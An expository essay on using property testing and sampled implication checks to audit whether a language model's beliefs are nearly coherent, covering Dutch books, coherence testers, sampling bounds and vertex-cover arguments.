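# How many sampled consistency checks certify that a model's beliefs are nearly coherent

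## The question, and how property testing approaches it

Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies what an algorithm can conclude about a very large object after looking at a small part of it. The algorithm gives an approximate verdict, either that the object has a certain property or that it is far from having it. Here the object is the collection of a language model's answers to factual questions, and the property is coherence, which for yes-or-no answers means that they could all be true together.

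A language model will label almost any statement true or false, or give it a probability, so an auditor who wants to examine its beliefs about medicine or law may face a million answers. Getting each answer takes one query, a request to the model about a single statement, and an auditor can usually make only some thousands of queries. With an answer key, the auditor could draw statements at random, mark the answers, and report the error rate with a margin of error. But many of the statements that matter most have no key. Nobody can mark a forecast until its outcome is known, and examiners cannot reliably mark other answers on subjects where the model is more accurate than they are.

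### Checks that need no answer key

An auditor without an answer key can still check a model's answers against each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) describe the general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Suppose a person can verify that some relation holds among several questions, and that this forces a second relation to hold among the true answers, whatever those are. If the model's answers break the second relation, at least one of them is wrong. In their example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must also give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win the cup without doing so. If the model gives 40 percent for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. The auditor can tell this before the first match, but can't tell which forecast is wrong.

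Fluri and colleagues also tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human who might grade it. Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling rights cannot change who is winning. Across 200,000 such positions, with seven symmetries applied to each, Leela's evaluation (on a scale from −1 to 1) changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. An auditor who tried only a hundred positions would have about a nine in ten chance of finding no change larger than 0.5. Fluri and colleagues note that one counterexample establishes inconsistency, whereas proving consistency is hard for most properties. This raises the question of how much consistency an auditor can infer from a long run of passed checks.

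Suppose a model is asked whether a creature is a sparrow, whether it is a bird, and whether it is an animal. Being a sparrow implies being a bird, and being a bird implies being an animal, so being a sparrow implies being an animal. The implication network is the list of known implications like these, including those derived by chaining others. The belief function assigns to each statement the model's answer. It is treated as fixed during the audit, which is an idealisation, since *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) gives reason to treat a language model as a mixture of views. An implication check compares the answers to two statements, one of which implies the other, and fails if the model holds the premise more strongly than the conclusion. For example, it fails if the model answers yes to "sparrow" and no to "bird", or gives "sparrow" a probability of 0.9 and "bird" 0.7. Answering no to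 "sparrow" and yes to "bird" passes, because the creature might be a finch.

Real failures look much like this. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) reports that Macaw, a question-answering model, answered yes to whether a sparrow is a bird, yes to whether a bird has feet, and no to whether a sparrow has feet. An auditor who takes "birds have feet" as a known rule needs only the first and last answers to find the inconsistency, because "a sparrow is a bird" then implies "a sparrow has feet". BeliefBank, a dataset used in that paper, supports two-answer checks of this kind. It holds 12,636 facts, each recording whether one of 601 predicates applies to one of 85 entities, and 4,060 rules, each stating that whatever has one predicate has another. A more recent test suite, in *From Token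 Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), similarly draws implication checks from knowledge graphs, together with checks on transitivity, negation and mutual exclusivity.

Coherence is a much weaker condition than truth. Suppose the creature is a sparrow, and the model answers yes to "sparrow", no to "bird" and no to "animal". Two of the three checks fail. The smallest change that restores coherence is to switch the "sparrow" answer to no, after which every check passes but every answer is false. Making all the answers true would take two changes, to "bird" and "animal".

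Andrews (2026) makes the corresponding point about probabilities in *Revealed Rationality*. Probabilities are coherent if they agree with some single probability distribution, which is a stronger condition than passing every implication check. Andrews proposes to test models for coherence using only their own responses, without labels or known outcomes, and notes that a model could satisfy all the axioms and still have a terrible prior. A coherence test can therefore show that a model is in error, but not that its beliefs are true. Incoherence may also help locate errors. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probabilities of seven frontier models obey the law of total probability, and found that persistent incoherence on an item was a signal of error against the truth.

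### What the auditor knows and what the auditor pays for

The auditor has the whole implication network, with all its statements and rules, and may study it at any length before asking the model anything. Only the number of answers the auditor requests from the model counts toward the complexity of the test. Computer scientists call this arrangement the massively parameterized model, and the network is the massive parameter.

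Newman (2010), in *Property Testing of Massively Parametrized Problems*, surveyed problems in which the tester is given a structure and must find out whether an unknown labelling of it has a fixed property. One of his older examples is almost exactly the auditor's problem. The structure is a partial order, each point has a value, and the values must never decrease as one moves up the order. If the points are statements ordered by implication, and the values are the model's confidence in them, then the labellings with the property are the belief functions that pass every implication check. Newman also observes that these tests first preprocess the structure and then sample the input, and that the preprocessing is substantial in all the positive results. It would help an auditor to analyse the implication network before querying the model, for instance to find which statements sit on many chains.

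The same model covers logical rules of other forms. *Testing Assignments to Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Chen, Valeriote and Yoshida, 2016) gives the tester full access to the rules and query access to an assignment of values to the variables. It ignores computing time and assumes that some assignment satisfies all the rules, since otherwise the tester could reject without making any queries. It also puts weights on the variables, so an auditor can make errors about drug interactions count for more than errors about sparrows.

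The choice of statements matters a great deal because the auditor's effort is counted in queries, not checks. A single check takes two queries, but a thousand answers contain 499,500 pairs, and the auditor can check every pair that the network links without further queries. If the auditor picks the thousand statements at random from a million, and each statement stands in an implication with twenty others, the expected number of linked pairs is only about ten. The same thousand queries spent on linked pairs give at least five hundred checks. In *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, Goldreich (2016) calls a tester that sees only the answers to random questions sample-based, and describes it as quite restricted because it cannot obtain related samples. An auditor who has only a random log of past answers faces the same restriction.

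All this assumes that the rules are true. BeliefBank's rules have confidence weights, and everyday generalisations have exceptions. If "birds can fly" is included as a rule, a model that correctly believes penguins can't fly will fail a check. Fluri and colleagues work mainly with rules that hold without exception, so every violation is a real error. The theory of testing makes the same assumption.

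### The definition of a tester

Let n be the number of statements and f the belief function. The distance between two belief functions is the share of statements on which they differ, and the distance of f from coherence is its distance from the nearest coherent belief function g:

distance(f) = minimum over coherent g of (number of statements x with f(x) ≠ g(x)) / n

The belief function is epsilon-far from coherent if this distance is at least epsilon, a threshold the auditor chooses. The answers about the creature on the windowsill were at distance 1/3. With a million statements and epsilon at 1 percent, an epsilon-far belief function needs at least 10,000 corrections to become coherent.

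A tester for coherence is a randomized procedure that receives n and epsilon, queries f on statements of its choice, and then accepts or rejects. Goldreich lays down two conditions, which for coherence read:

- if f is coherent, the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3;
- if f is epsilon-far from coherent, the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3.

The query complexity of the problem is the number of queries that the best tester needs in the worst case. The probabilities in the two conditions come only from the tester's own random choices; Rubinfeld and Shapira, in *Sublinear Time Algorithms*, rule out any assumption about which inputs are likely. The conditions must hold for every belief function, so a tester's guarantee does not depend on a theory of how language models usually go wrong. This is the guarantee's main attraction, but it is also a reason to expect pessimistic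 numbers, because the guarantee has to cover belief functions that no actual model is likely to have.

A tester has one-sided error if it always accepts a coherent belief function, and two-sided error if it may occasionally reject one. An auditor who rejects only after finding a failed check has one-sided error, because a coherent belief function fails no check. The 2/3 figure is a convention, and repeating the test improves on it. With one-sided error, the auditor can run the tester five times and reject if any run rejects, which leaves at most a 1/243 chance (about 0.4 percent) of accepting an epsilon-far belief function. With two-sided error, the auditor has to follow the majority of the runs, and the chance of error after five runs can still be as high as 21 percent.

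For some properties, two-sided error is still the only practical choice. Goldreich's example is deciding whether more than half the bits in a long string are ones. A small random sample answers this well enough if the tester may sometimes err in either direction. A tester that must never reject a true majority has to read about half the string, because no smaller sample can rule out a majority. Implication checks are easier because two answers can be enough to rule out coherence.

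Testers also differ in when they choose their queries. A non-adaptive tester fixes all its queries before it sees any answer, so the auditor can send them as one batch and reuse the batch on other models. An adaptive tester chooses each query based on the answers so far. After a yes to "sparrow", for example, it might ask about things that being a sparrow implies. If the answers are yes or no, fewer than 2^q non-adaptive queries can replace q adaptive ones, because the auditor can include every query the adaptive tester might ask. Replacing ten adaptive queries this way takes 1,023 non-adaptive ones, so adaptivity could still save many queries.

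These definitions come from program checking, which deals with a problem like the auditor's. A programmer has a program that should compute some function but no trusted copy to compare it with, and wants to know whether it is right on most inputs. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test for functions that should respect addition, which picks x and y at random and checks whether f(x) + f(y) equals f(x + y). The test needs only the program's own outputs. Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan generalised the approach in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996). They call a characterization by local rules robust if any function far from obeying all the rules must break a substantial share of them. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron then made testing a subject of its own and extended it to graphs in *Property Testing and its connection to Learning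 and Approximation*. Their algorithms test whether a graph is, for example, k-colorable (k colors suffice to give neighbours different ones) or far from it. In the report version of November 1996, the number of queries is constant regardless of the graph's size.

### What acceptance means

The definition lets a tester accept or reject any belief function that is incoherent but not epsilon-far from coherent. With a million statements and epsilon at 1 percent, these are the belief functions that need between 1 and 9,999 corrections to become coherent.

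Without the gap, no tester could be fast. Rubinfeld and Shapira explain why with a list of numbers that should never decrease. An algorithm that skips even one entry can go wrong, because that entry may be the only one out of order. A belief audit produces such a list when it asks for the probabilities that tomorrow's temperature will exceed 30 degrees, 29 degrees, 28 degrees and so on, which should never decrease because each statement implies the next. If only one of a million answers is out of place, a thousand random queries have a one in a thousand chance of including it. Rubinfeld and Shapira consider it not too harmful to pass a list that is nearly in order, and "not a big injustice to fail" it.

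Whether an auditor can accept an approximate verdict depends on the use. Goldreich lists several situations in which such a verdict is worth having. Two of them fit the auditor, who by assumption cannot read the whole object and can use the test as a quick screen before a slower examination. A third, in which every object is known beforehand to be either perfect or far from it, probably does not fit language models, because the seven in *Latent Coherence* differed about 4.5-fold in coherence, which looks more like a matter of degree. In the remaining situation, an almost coherent object is good enough. That may be true for trivia, but when a model advises on doses, a few contradictions among a million answers could be the ones that matter, and a tester with epsilon at 1 percent is not guaranteed to detect them.

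Acceptance therefore means that the model's beliefs are "probably not epsilon-far from coherent", though they may still be incoherent. "Probably" describes the procedure: the tester rejects an epsilon-far belief function with probability at least 2/3, or higher if the test is repeated. The chance that this particular model is epsilon-far also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand. If a tester with one-sided error rejects, that proves the beliefs are incoherent and gives the auditor the clashing answers. It doesn't show that the model is epsilon-far, because the sample may have included the only inconsistent pair in the network.

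## What implication checks show about coherence and what they miss

Running every implication check in the network eliminates sampling error, but a model's answers could pass them all and still be incoherent, because each check compares only two answers and some logical relations involve more. How much the checks miss depends on the rules that connect the statements and on whether the model gives yes-or-no answers or probabilities.

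### Coherent probabilities and Dutch books

Here, a possible world is a way to mark every statement true or false without breaking any rule. For example, the rule that being a sparrow implies being a bird forbids marking "sparrow" true and "bird" false, but allows the other three combinations. Yes-or-no answers are coherent if they match some possible world.

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines probabilities as coherent if a single distribution over possible worlds produces all of them. The weights of the worlds in which a statement is true must add up to its stated probability. Probabilities of 0.2 for "sparrow" and 0.7 for "bird" are coherent because we can put weight 0.2 on the world where both are true, 0.5 on the world where only "bird" is true, and 0.3 on the world where neither is. No weights give 0.9 for "sparrow" and 0.7 for "bird",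 because "bird" is true in every world where "sparrow" is true.

Bruno de Finetti found an equivalent condition in terms of betting. In his setup, a model that gives a statement probability p will buy or sell, at price p, a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of such trades on which the model loses money in every possible world. De Finetti's theorem, which Andrews states in both directions, is that probabilities for a finite collection of statements are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists.

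A failed implication check always gives a Dutch book. If the model assigns 0.9 to "sparrow" and 0.7 to "bird", an arbitrageur can sell it a "sparrow" ticket for 0.90 and buy a "bird" ticket from it for 0.70, gaining 0.20 up front. If the creature is a sparrow, both tickets pay 1 and the payments cancel. If it is another kind of bird, only the "bird" ticket pays, and the arbitrageur collects another 1. If it isn't a bird, neither ticket pays. The arbitrageur gains at least 0.20 in every case.

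One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the probabilities come from a distribution over worlds, then the price of each ticket equals its average payout under that distribution. Any combination of trades therefore has an average profit of zero, so it cannot make a profit in every world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved this half in 1955. The proof of the other half uses geometry. Each world can be written as a list of zeros and ones. The coherent lists of probabilities are the weighted averages of these lists, and they form a convex body with the worlds at its corners. If a list of probabilities lies outside the body, some flat surface separates the two, and the coefficients in its equation give the number of each ticket the arbitrageur should buy or sell.

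### When passing every check is enough

If the only logical relations in the network are implications between single statements, beliefs that pass every implication check are coherent. This follows directly for yes-or-no answers, because answers that break no implication describe a possible world. The result also holds for probabilities, but requires a short proof.

Suppose the model gives each statement x a probability p(x), with p(A) ≤ p(B) whenever A implies B. Draw a number t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and mark every statement with p(x) ≥ t as true.

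- The result is always a possible world. If A implies B and A is true, then p(B) ≥ p(A) ≥ t, so B is true as well.
- The chance that x comes out true is the chance that t is at most p(x), which is p(x).

The random threshold therefore defines a distribution over possible worlds that reproduces all of the model's probabilities, which is what coherence requires. If the model assigns 0.2 to "sparrow", 0.7 to "bird" and 0.9 to "animal", then all three statements are true with probability 0.2, only "bird" and "animal" with probability 0.5, only "animal" with 0.2, and none with 0.1.

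*Two Poset Polytopes* (Stanley, 1986) states the same fact geometrically. The assignments of numbers between 0 and 1 that never decrease along a partial order form a convex body whose corners are those that use only 0 and 1. Stanley also points out that the inequalities between immediate neighbours in the order imply all the others. An auditor who has all the model's answers can therefore skip "sparrow implies animal" after checking "sparrow implies bird" and "bird implies animal".

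The argument depends on the network having no logical relations except implications. If some statements also exclude each other, with a low threshold they can all be marked true, and the result is not a possible world.

### Sums that pairs of answers cannot reveal

A model can pass every implication check on pairs of statements and still be far from coherent. For example, a model might give each of ten teams a 0.5 probability of winning a tournament that only one can win. "Team A wins" implies "team B does not win", so the auditor checks that the probability of the first is no greater than that of the second. Both are 0.5, so the check passes for all 45 pairs of teams. But the ten probabilities sum to 5, and coherent ones would sum to at most 1. At least one team's coherent probability would therefore be 0.1 or less, so the model's answer for that team must move by at least 0.4. If an arbitrageur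 sells the model a ticket on each team at a price of 0.5, and each ticket pays 1 if its team wins, the arbitrageur collects 5 and pays out at most 1.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, report a milder failure of this kind in stock forecasts. They divided a stock's next daily return by its recent standard deviation and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability that the result z would fall in various ranges. In one especially incoherent set of answers, the probabilities were 0.4000 for z between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for z between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for z between −1 and 1. A return in either narrow range is also in the wide one, and both implication checks pass by wide margins. But the narrow ranges don't overlap and together make up the wide one, so their probabilities should sum to 0.8167 instead of 0.7833.

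To exploit the gap, the arbitrageur buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the return is. The sale brings in 0.8167/3 and the purchases cost 0.7833/3, which leaves a sure profit of about 0.011 per unit staked.

Answers about statements that do not exclude each other can fail in a similar way. Hess and Levine give a weather example. The probability of "warm" plus the probability of "rainy", minus the probability of "warm and rainy", is the probability that at least one of them holds, so it cannot exceed 1. A model that answers 0.8 for "warm", 0.7 for "rainy" and 0.3 for "warm and rainy" passes both implication checks, because 0.3 is less than 0.8 and 0.7. But 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.2, so the answers are incoherent, even though the auditor never asked about "warm or rainy".

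The auditor could also check that the probabilities in every group of mutually exclusive statements sum to at most 1. This would catch the error in the ten-team example. Stanley's paper covers a family of networks for which such checks are sufficient, those whose statements can be arranged in a partial order so that two exclude each other exactly when one lies above the other. Some other networks need further checks. Suppose five people sit at a round table and a committee may not include two neighbours. If a model gives each person a 0.5 chance of being chosen, the probabilities for each pair of neighbours sum to exactly 1. No three people are mutually exclusive, so every group check passes. But the committee can have at most two members, so the five probabilities should sum to at most 2, and they sum to 2.5.

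Checks on larger groups of answers can catch more incoherence, but they can still miss some. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) arranges these checks as a ladder, where rung k contains the checks that involve at most k statements. Each rung is at least as strict as the one below, and only the top rung, where a check may involve every statement, is equivalent to full coherence. For example, suppose a model assigns probability 0.1 to each of a hundred mutually exclusive statements. Any ten of these probabilities sum to 1, which is coherent, so the model passes every check on ten statements. But all hundred sum to 10, when they should sum to at most 1.

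Checking the top rung also takes a lot of computation. Andrews's method finds the best Dutch book with a linear program, which takes time polynomial in the number of possible worlds, but thirty logically unrelated statements already have about a billion worlds. Dragonevskiy notes that the checks on any fixed rung take polynomial time, whereas deciding full coherence is NP-complete. No known method is fast in every case, so an auditor could have all the answers and still be unable to tell whether they are coherent.

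### Yes-or-no answers

If every rule concerns two statements, checking pairs of answers is enough to test whether yes-or-no beliefs are coherent. A model that answers yes for two of the ten teams fails the check on those two, and a model that answers yes for one team or none matches a possible world. The same holds for any set of such rules, because yes-or-no answers that match no possible world must break at least one rule, and checking the two answers it concerns reveals the violation. The ten answers of 0.5, by contrast, obeyed the rule for every pair, and their incoherence appeared only in their sum.

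Testing a rule about three statements requires checking all three answers together. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, give the example of "the earth is flat", "the earth has a blue sky" and "flat planets have red skies". Any two of these can be true together, but not all three, so a model that answers yes to all of them passes every check on pairs. Some rules involve more statements. If one of ten teams must win a tournament, a model that answers no for every team is inconsistent, but any nine of its answers are consistent.

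This last model may not have made a mistake. If the teams are evenly matched, each has a 0.1 probability of winning, so "no" is the sensible answer to each question taken alone. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, after a ticket holder who believes of each ticket that it will lose, but also believes that some ticket will win. The model's yes-or-no answers are incoherent even though its probabilities would be perfectly coherent.

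### Whether beliefs ought to be coherent

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, described the best-known case of apparently rational inconsistency. An author believes every statement in a new book. But readers have found errors in the author's earlier books, so the author writes in the preface, and believes, that at least one statement in this one is false. Each belief seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true. A language model that answers a million questions and then agrees that at least one of those answers is wrong is in the same position.

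Makinson's tentative reply was to separate the rationality of each belief from the rationality of the set. The example shows that each belief is rational, and the paradox appears only if one takes this to show that the whole set is rational. He accepted the "perhaps unwelcome" consequence that the author must change some belief to have a rational set, though he did not say which. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson 2012), he was more tolerant of inconsistency. He concluded that inconsistent belief can be rational, and looked for criteria for when a person may reasonably keep an inconsistent set. He also treated as unreliable the rule that whoever believes two statements should believe their conjunction. Other philosophers deny that the author's beliefs are inconsistent.

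Replacing yes and no with probabilities also removes the conflict. Suppose the book contains a thousand statements, and the author gives each a probability of 0.999 and treats their errors as independent. The probability that all of them are true is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 0.37, so the author should give the preface a probability of about 0.63. These probabilities are coherent, and the inconsistency arises only when the author rounds each of them up to a yes.

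This rounding can't cause a failure in a check with a single premise. Suppose a model has coherent probabilities and answers yes whenever the probability is at least some fixed threshold. Its yes answers then form one of the worlds in the threshold argument, so they respect every implication between single statements. Rounding coherent probabilities in this way therefore can't explain why a model fails such a check. It can explain some failures in checks with several premises, because doubts add up. Ernest Adams proved that the doubt about a conclusion (one minus its probability) can be as large as the sum of the doubts about its premises, and Dragonevskiy extends this theorem to approximately coherent probabilities. Two premises at 0.9 each guarantee only 0.8 for their joint conclusion, so a model with a threshold of 0.85 may reasonably answer yes to both premises and no to the conclusion.

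The two paradoxes would also affect an audit differently. The author becomes consistent after one correction, to the preface. For a model with a million answers, that is one answer in a million, far below any useful epsilon. Tournaments with ten evenly matched entrants need one correction in every ten answers. An auditor who asked yes-or-no questions about many such tournaments could find a model 10 percent away from coherence even though its underlying probabilities were perfectly coherent. The auditor would do better to ask for the probabilities.

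The traditional argument that probabilities should be coherent is the threat of a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone whose probabilities are incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the main objections to this argument. People with incoherent beliefs can decline to bet, and if the bets run the other way, the same prices guarantee them a gain. Also, when a person has no idea whether some logical truth holds, a confidence of 0.5 seems reasonable, although it exposes them to a sure loss. This last objection applies somewhat to an implication network that contains consequences of long mathematical proofs, but hardly at all to one about sparrows and birds. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that the argument ties beliefs to preferences, which are not clearly relevant to assessing beliefs. The tie is even weaker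 for a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that a model cannot receive a payment and might not care about one.

The accuracy argument uses squared error instead of bets. It scores each probability by the square of its difference from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and adds up the scores. James Joyce showed in 1998 that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every possible world. The model that gave each of ten teams 0.5 has a total error of 2.5 whatever the result. Giving each team 0.1 would have reduced the error to 0.9 if one of them won and 0.1 if none did. Dragonevskiy shows that partial repairs also help, because moving the probabilities to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints on any rung of the ladder reduces the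 squared error in every world. For example, changing 0.9 for "sparrow" and 0.7 for "bird" to 0.8 for both reduces it by at least 0.02 whatever the creature is. This seems the better reason to care about implication checks, since it makes them useful even where they fall short of full coherence.

The argument assumes that the believer aims at the truth. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a language model trained only to predict text has no such aim. Its task is to reproduce the patterns in text whose writers weren't trying to agree with one another, so a faithful model of that text may well be incoherent. Dragonevskiy gives an example in which half of the text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it, and the two usually write in different styles. If 70 percent of the text in the first style comes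 from the first author, and 70 percent in the second style from the second, the best possible predictor assigns the claim a probability of 0.7 when asked in the first style and 0.3 when asked in the second.

Hofweber and colleagues hold that developers can make a model aim at truth by training it further with rewards for truthful answers, and that norms of coherence then apply to it much as they apply to people. They concede that the feedback may reward what the raters believe rather than what is true. They add that a model trained first to imitate its sources and then to be truthful faces conflicting demands, so when it gives inconsistent answers, an observer can't easily tell whether it has failed to be rational or succeeded in imitating its sources. An auditor who only wants to know whether users can rely on the answers doesn't need to settle this, because at least one of the answers is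 wrong either way.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as one of four conditions for saying that something inside a model represents its beliefs, along with accuracy, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the output. They expect models, like people, to be coherent only to a degree. They argue that coherence alone is too weak to identify beliefs, because other properties of sentences satisfy it nearly as well as truth does. A model that tracked what most Westerners believe, instead of what is true, could look coherent on most test sets.

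Inconsistent answers may also come from more than one believer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) lists several possible holders of a model's beliefs, including the base model, a single instance with a particular text in its context, and the model while it plays a particular persona. The same work found that beliefs shift meaningfully as a model deliberates, so two instances of one model can differ without either being incoherent. The method of asking can introduce errors too. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), when a model's reported probabilities fit no single distribution, either its underlying beliefs break the axioms of probability or the elicitation method failed to capture them faithfully. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster who assesses the weather, and testing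 for coherence only within that role.

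## Distance from coherence and the share of checks that fail

Auditors usually summarise consistency checks by the failure rate, the share of checks that fail. The definition of a tester uses the distance from coherence, the smallest share of answers that must change to make the whole set coherent. These two measures can rank models in opposite orders. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which looks for Dutch books in language models' probabilities, tests models on six nested events and counts a violation whenever a narrower event gets a higher probability than a broader one. Suppose one model answers 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, from the narrowest event to the broadest, and another answers 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Of the 15 pairs of events, the first model fails on five and the second on three. But the first model becomes coherent if its 0.9 is lowered to 0.1, while the second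 needs three changes.

For yes-or-no answers, the share of wrong answers is at least the distance from coherence. The true answers are coherent, so correcting every wrong answer restores coherence, and the distance is the smallest share of answers that must change to do that. The failure rate can exceed the share of wrong answers, because a single wrong answer can cause any number of failures.

### What a run of passed checks proves

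Suppose an auditor draws k checks independently from some fixed distribution, and all of them pass. If the failure rate under that distribution is r, then

chance of a clean run = (1 − r)^k ≤ e^(−rk)

The right-hand side falls to about 5 percent when rk reaches 3. If the failure rate were above 3/k, the chance of a clean run would be less than about 5 percent, so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/k. Under the exact formula, showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 clean checks, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

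In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can claim a risk below 1 percent, but not a risk of zero.

The bound holds for any model and any number of statements. Checking 299 implications gives the same bound on the failure rate whether they are drawn from a thousand or a billion. But the bound requires the checks to be independent. Suppose an auditor asks once whether the creature is a sparrow and compares the answer with 300 things that being a sparrow implies. These checks are not independent, because if the model's answer to "sparrow" is no, all 300 pass whatever its other answers are.

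The bound also applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled. Suppose the auditor asks whether a river will rise above 1 centimetre, above 2 centimetres, and so on up to 1,000. The model answers no for every height up to 500 and yes for every height beyond. Of the 999 implications between neighbouring heights, only the one from 501 to 500 fails, and a random sample of 299 would miss it about 70 percent of the time. Of all 499,500 pairs of heights, 250,000 fail, so a handful of checks would almost certainly find a failure. Checking only neighbouring heights is enough when the auditor has every answer, but it can make an auditor who samples much more likely to miss the incoherence.

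### Many failures from one error, and few failures from many

A model can fail every check and still be nearly coherent. For example, suppose a network has 1,000,000 statements, of which 999,999 each say that a particular species lives on Earth and one says that there is life on Earth. Each species statement implies the general one, and there are no other rules. A model that accepts every species statement but denies the general one fails every check. Changing that one answer would make its answers coherent, so its distance from coherence is one in a million. Awkward wording in the general question could be enough to cause this.

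The share of checks that fail can be much smaller than the distance from coherence. In another network of 1,000,000 statements, 10,000 pairs each consist of an accepted premise and a denied conclusion. No two pairs share a statement, and the statements in them take part in no other implications. Each pair therefore needs its own correction, so the distance is 1 percent. The remaining 980,000 statements are connected by 100 million implications, all satisfied. Only 10,000 of the 100,010,000 checks fail, or about 0.01 percent.

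An auditor who draws 299 checks from this second network has about a 97 percent chance of seeing no failures. The auditor would then correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1 percent, but would be wrong to conclude the same about the distance from coherence. Finding a failure with 95 percent probability takes about 30,000 checks, or about 60,000 queries if the auditor draws each pair separately.

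### Vertex covers and matchings

*Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) describes the challenge of property testing as relating the tester's behaviour to the distance from the property. For implication checks, *Monotonicity testing over general poset domains* (Fischer, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2002) gives an exact relation. Each statement is a point, and a line joins two statements whenever the check on them fails, including checks on implications that follow by chaining others. The smallest number of answers that must change for every check to pass equals the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is the smallest set of points that includes at least one end of every line.

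Any repair must change at least one answer in every failed pair, so the changed statements form a vertex cover. Conversely, any vertex cover gives a repair that keeps every answer outside the cover. No two kept answers clash, because the cover contains at least one statement from every failed pair. The repair gives each statement in the cover the highest confidence among the kept statements that imply it, or zero if there are none. With yes-or-no answers, this means answering yes if some kept "yes" implies the statement, and no otherwise. A repaired statement's confidence cannot exceed that of a kept statement it implies, because it is either zero or the confidence of a kept statement that implies both. The other checks pass for similar reasons.

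In the example about life on Earth, the one denied statement is a vertex cover by itself. The river example shows why the graph must include chained implications. If the graph included only implications between neighbouring heights, it would have a single line, which one point covers, but the model has to change 500 answers to become coherent.

To prove that a model needs many corrections, an auditor can look for a matching, which is a set of lines that share no points. Here, that means a set of contradictory pairs that share no statements. Each pair needs its own correction, so the number of corrections is at least the size of the largest matching. For yes-or-no answers, the fewest corrections needed equals the size of the largest matching. This is because every failed pair joins an accepted premise to a denied conclusion, so every line runs between two groups of points, the accepted statements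 and the denied ones. By Kőnig's theorem, the largest matching in such a graph is the same size as the smallest vertex cover. *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (2025) uses this argument for statements arranged in a hypercube, while Fischer and colleagues prove the general case with Dilworth's theorem on partial orders.

An epsilon-far set of N yes-or-no answers therefore contains at least epsilon times N disjoint contradictory pairs. With a million statements and epsilon at 1 percent, that is at least 10,000 pairs. The second network above had exactly 10,000 failures, the fewest possible for a million answers at that distance.

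The guaranteed number of disjoint failed pairs is only half as large for graded answers, because one statement can be the conclusion of one failed check and the premise of another. If a model gives "sparrow" 0.9, "bird" 0.7 and "animal" 0.5, all three checks fail. Any two of the failed pairs share a statement, so the largest matching has one pair. But changing one answer leaves the other two in conflict, so the model needs two corrections. The number of corrections needed is never more than twice the number of pairs in the largest matching. If we pick disjoint failed pairs until no more fit, every failed pair contains a statement from a picked pair, so the statements in the picked pairs form a vertex cover with two statements per pair.

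### Converting a failure rate into a distance

An auditor who knows the number of implications in the network can use these results to turn a failure rate into limits on the distance. Let L be the number of implications, including chained ones, and suppose the auditor draws checks uniformly from them. An epsilon-far set of yes-or-no answers has at least epsilon times N failed pairs, so

failure rate ≥ epsilon × N / L

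There is also a limit in the other direction. If no statement takes part in more than D implications, each correction can account for at most D failures, which gives

failure rate ≤ D × distance × N / L

Suppose every statement appears in twenty implications, so that L is ten times N. A failure rate of 1 percent then means the distance is between 0.5 and 10 percent. With 299 clean checks, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the distance is below 10 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 2,995 clean checks, however many statements there are. For graded answers, the upper limits on the distance double.

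Fischer and colleagues turn this reasoning into a tester for graded answers. If the network has at most c implications per statement, 4c/epsilon random checks are enough to reject an epsilon-far belief function with probability at least 2/3. Because the number of checks grows with c, this works well in sparse networks, but in dense ones sampling statements instead of pairs can need fewer queries.

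*Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (Yoshida, 2026) shows that when a model is far from coherent, failures cannot be rare among both immediate and chained implications. In a set of disjoint contradictory pairs of yes-or-no answers, a chain of immediate implications leads from each accepted premise to its denied conclusion, so at least one link in each chain must fail. The pairs can be grouped by the first link that fails. Every premise in a group leads to that link, and the link leads to every conclusion in the group, so each premise implies all the conclusions. A group of m pairs therefore produces m² failed checks. If M disjoint pairs fall into F groups, at least F immediate implications fail, and at least M²/F checks fail in total.

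In the river example, all 500 disjoint pairs pass through a single failed link, which gives the 250,000 failures. For graded answers, Yoshida gets a quarter of the figure for yes-or-no answers. One of Yoshida's testers therefore draws some checks from the immediate implications and others from the full set.

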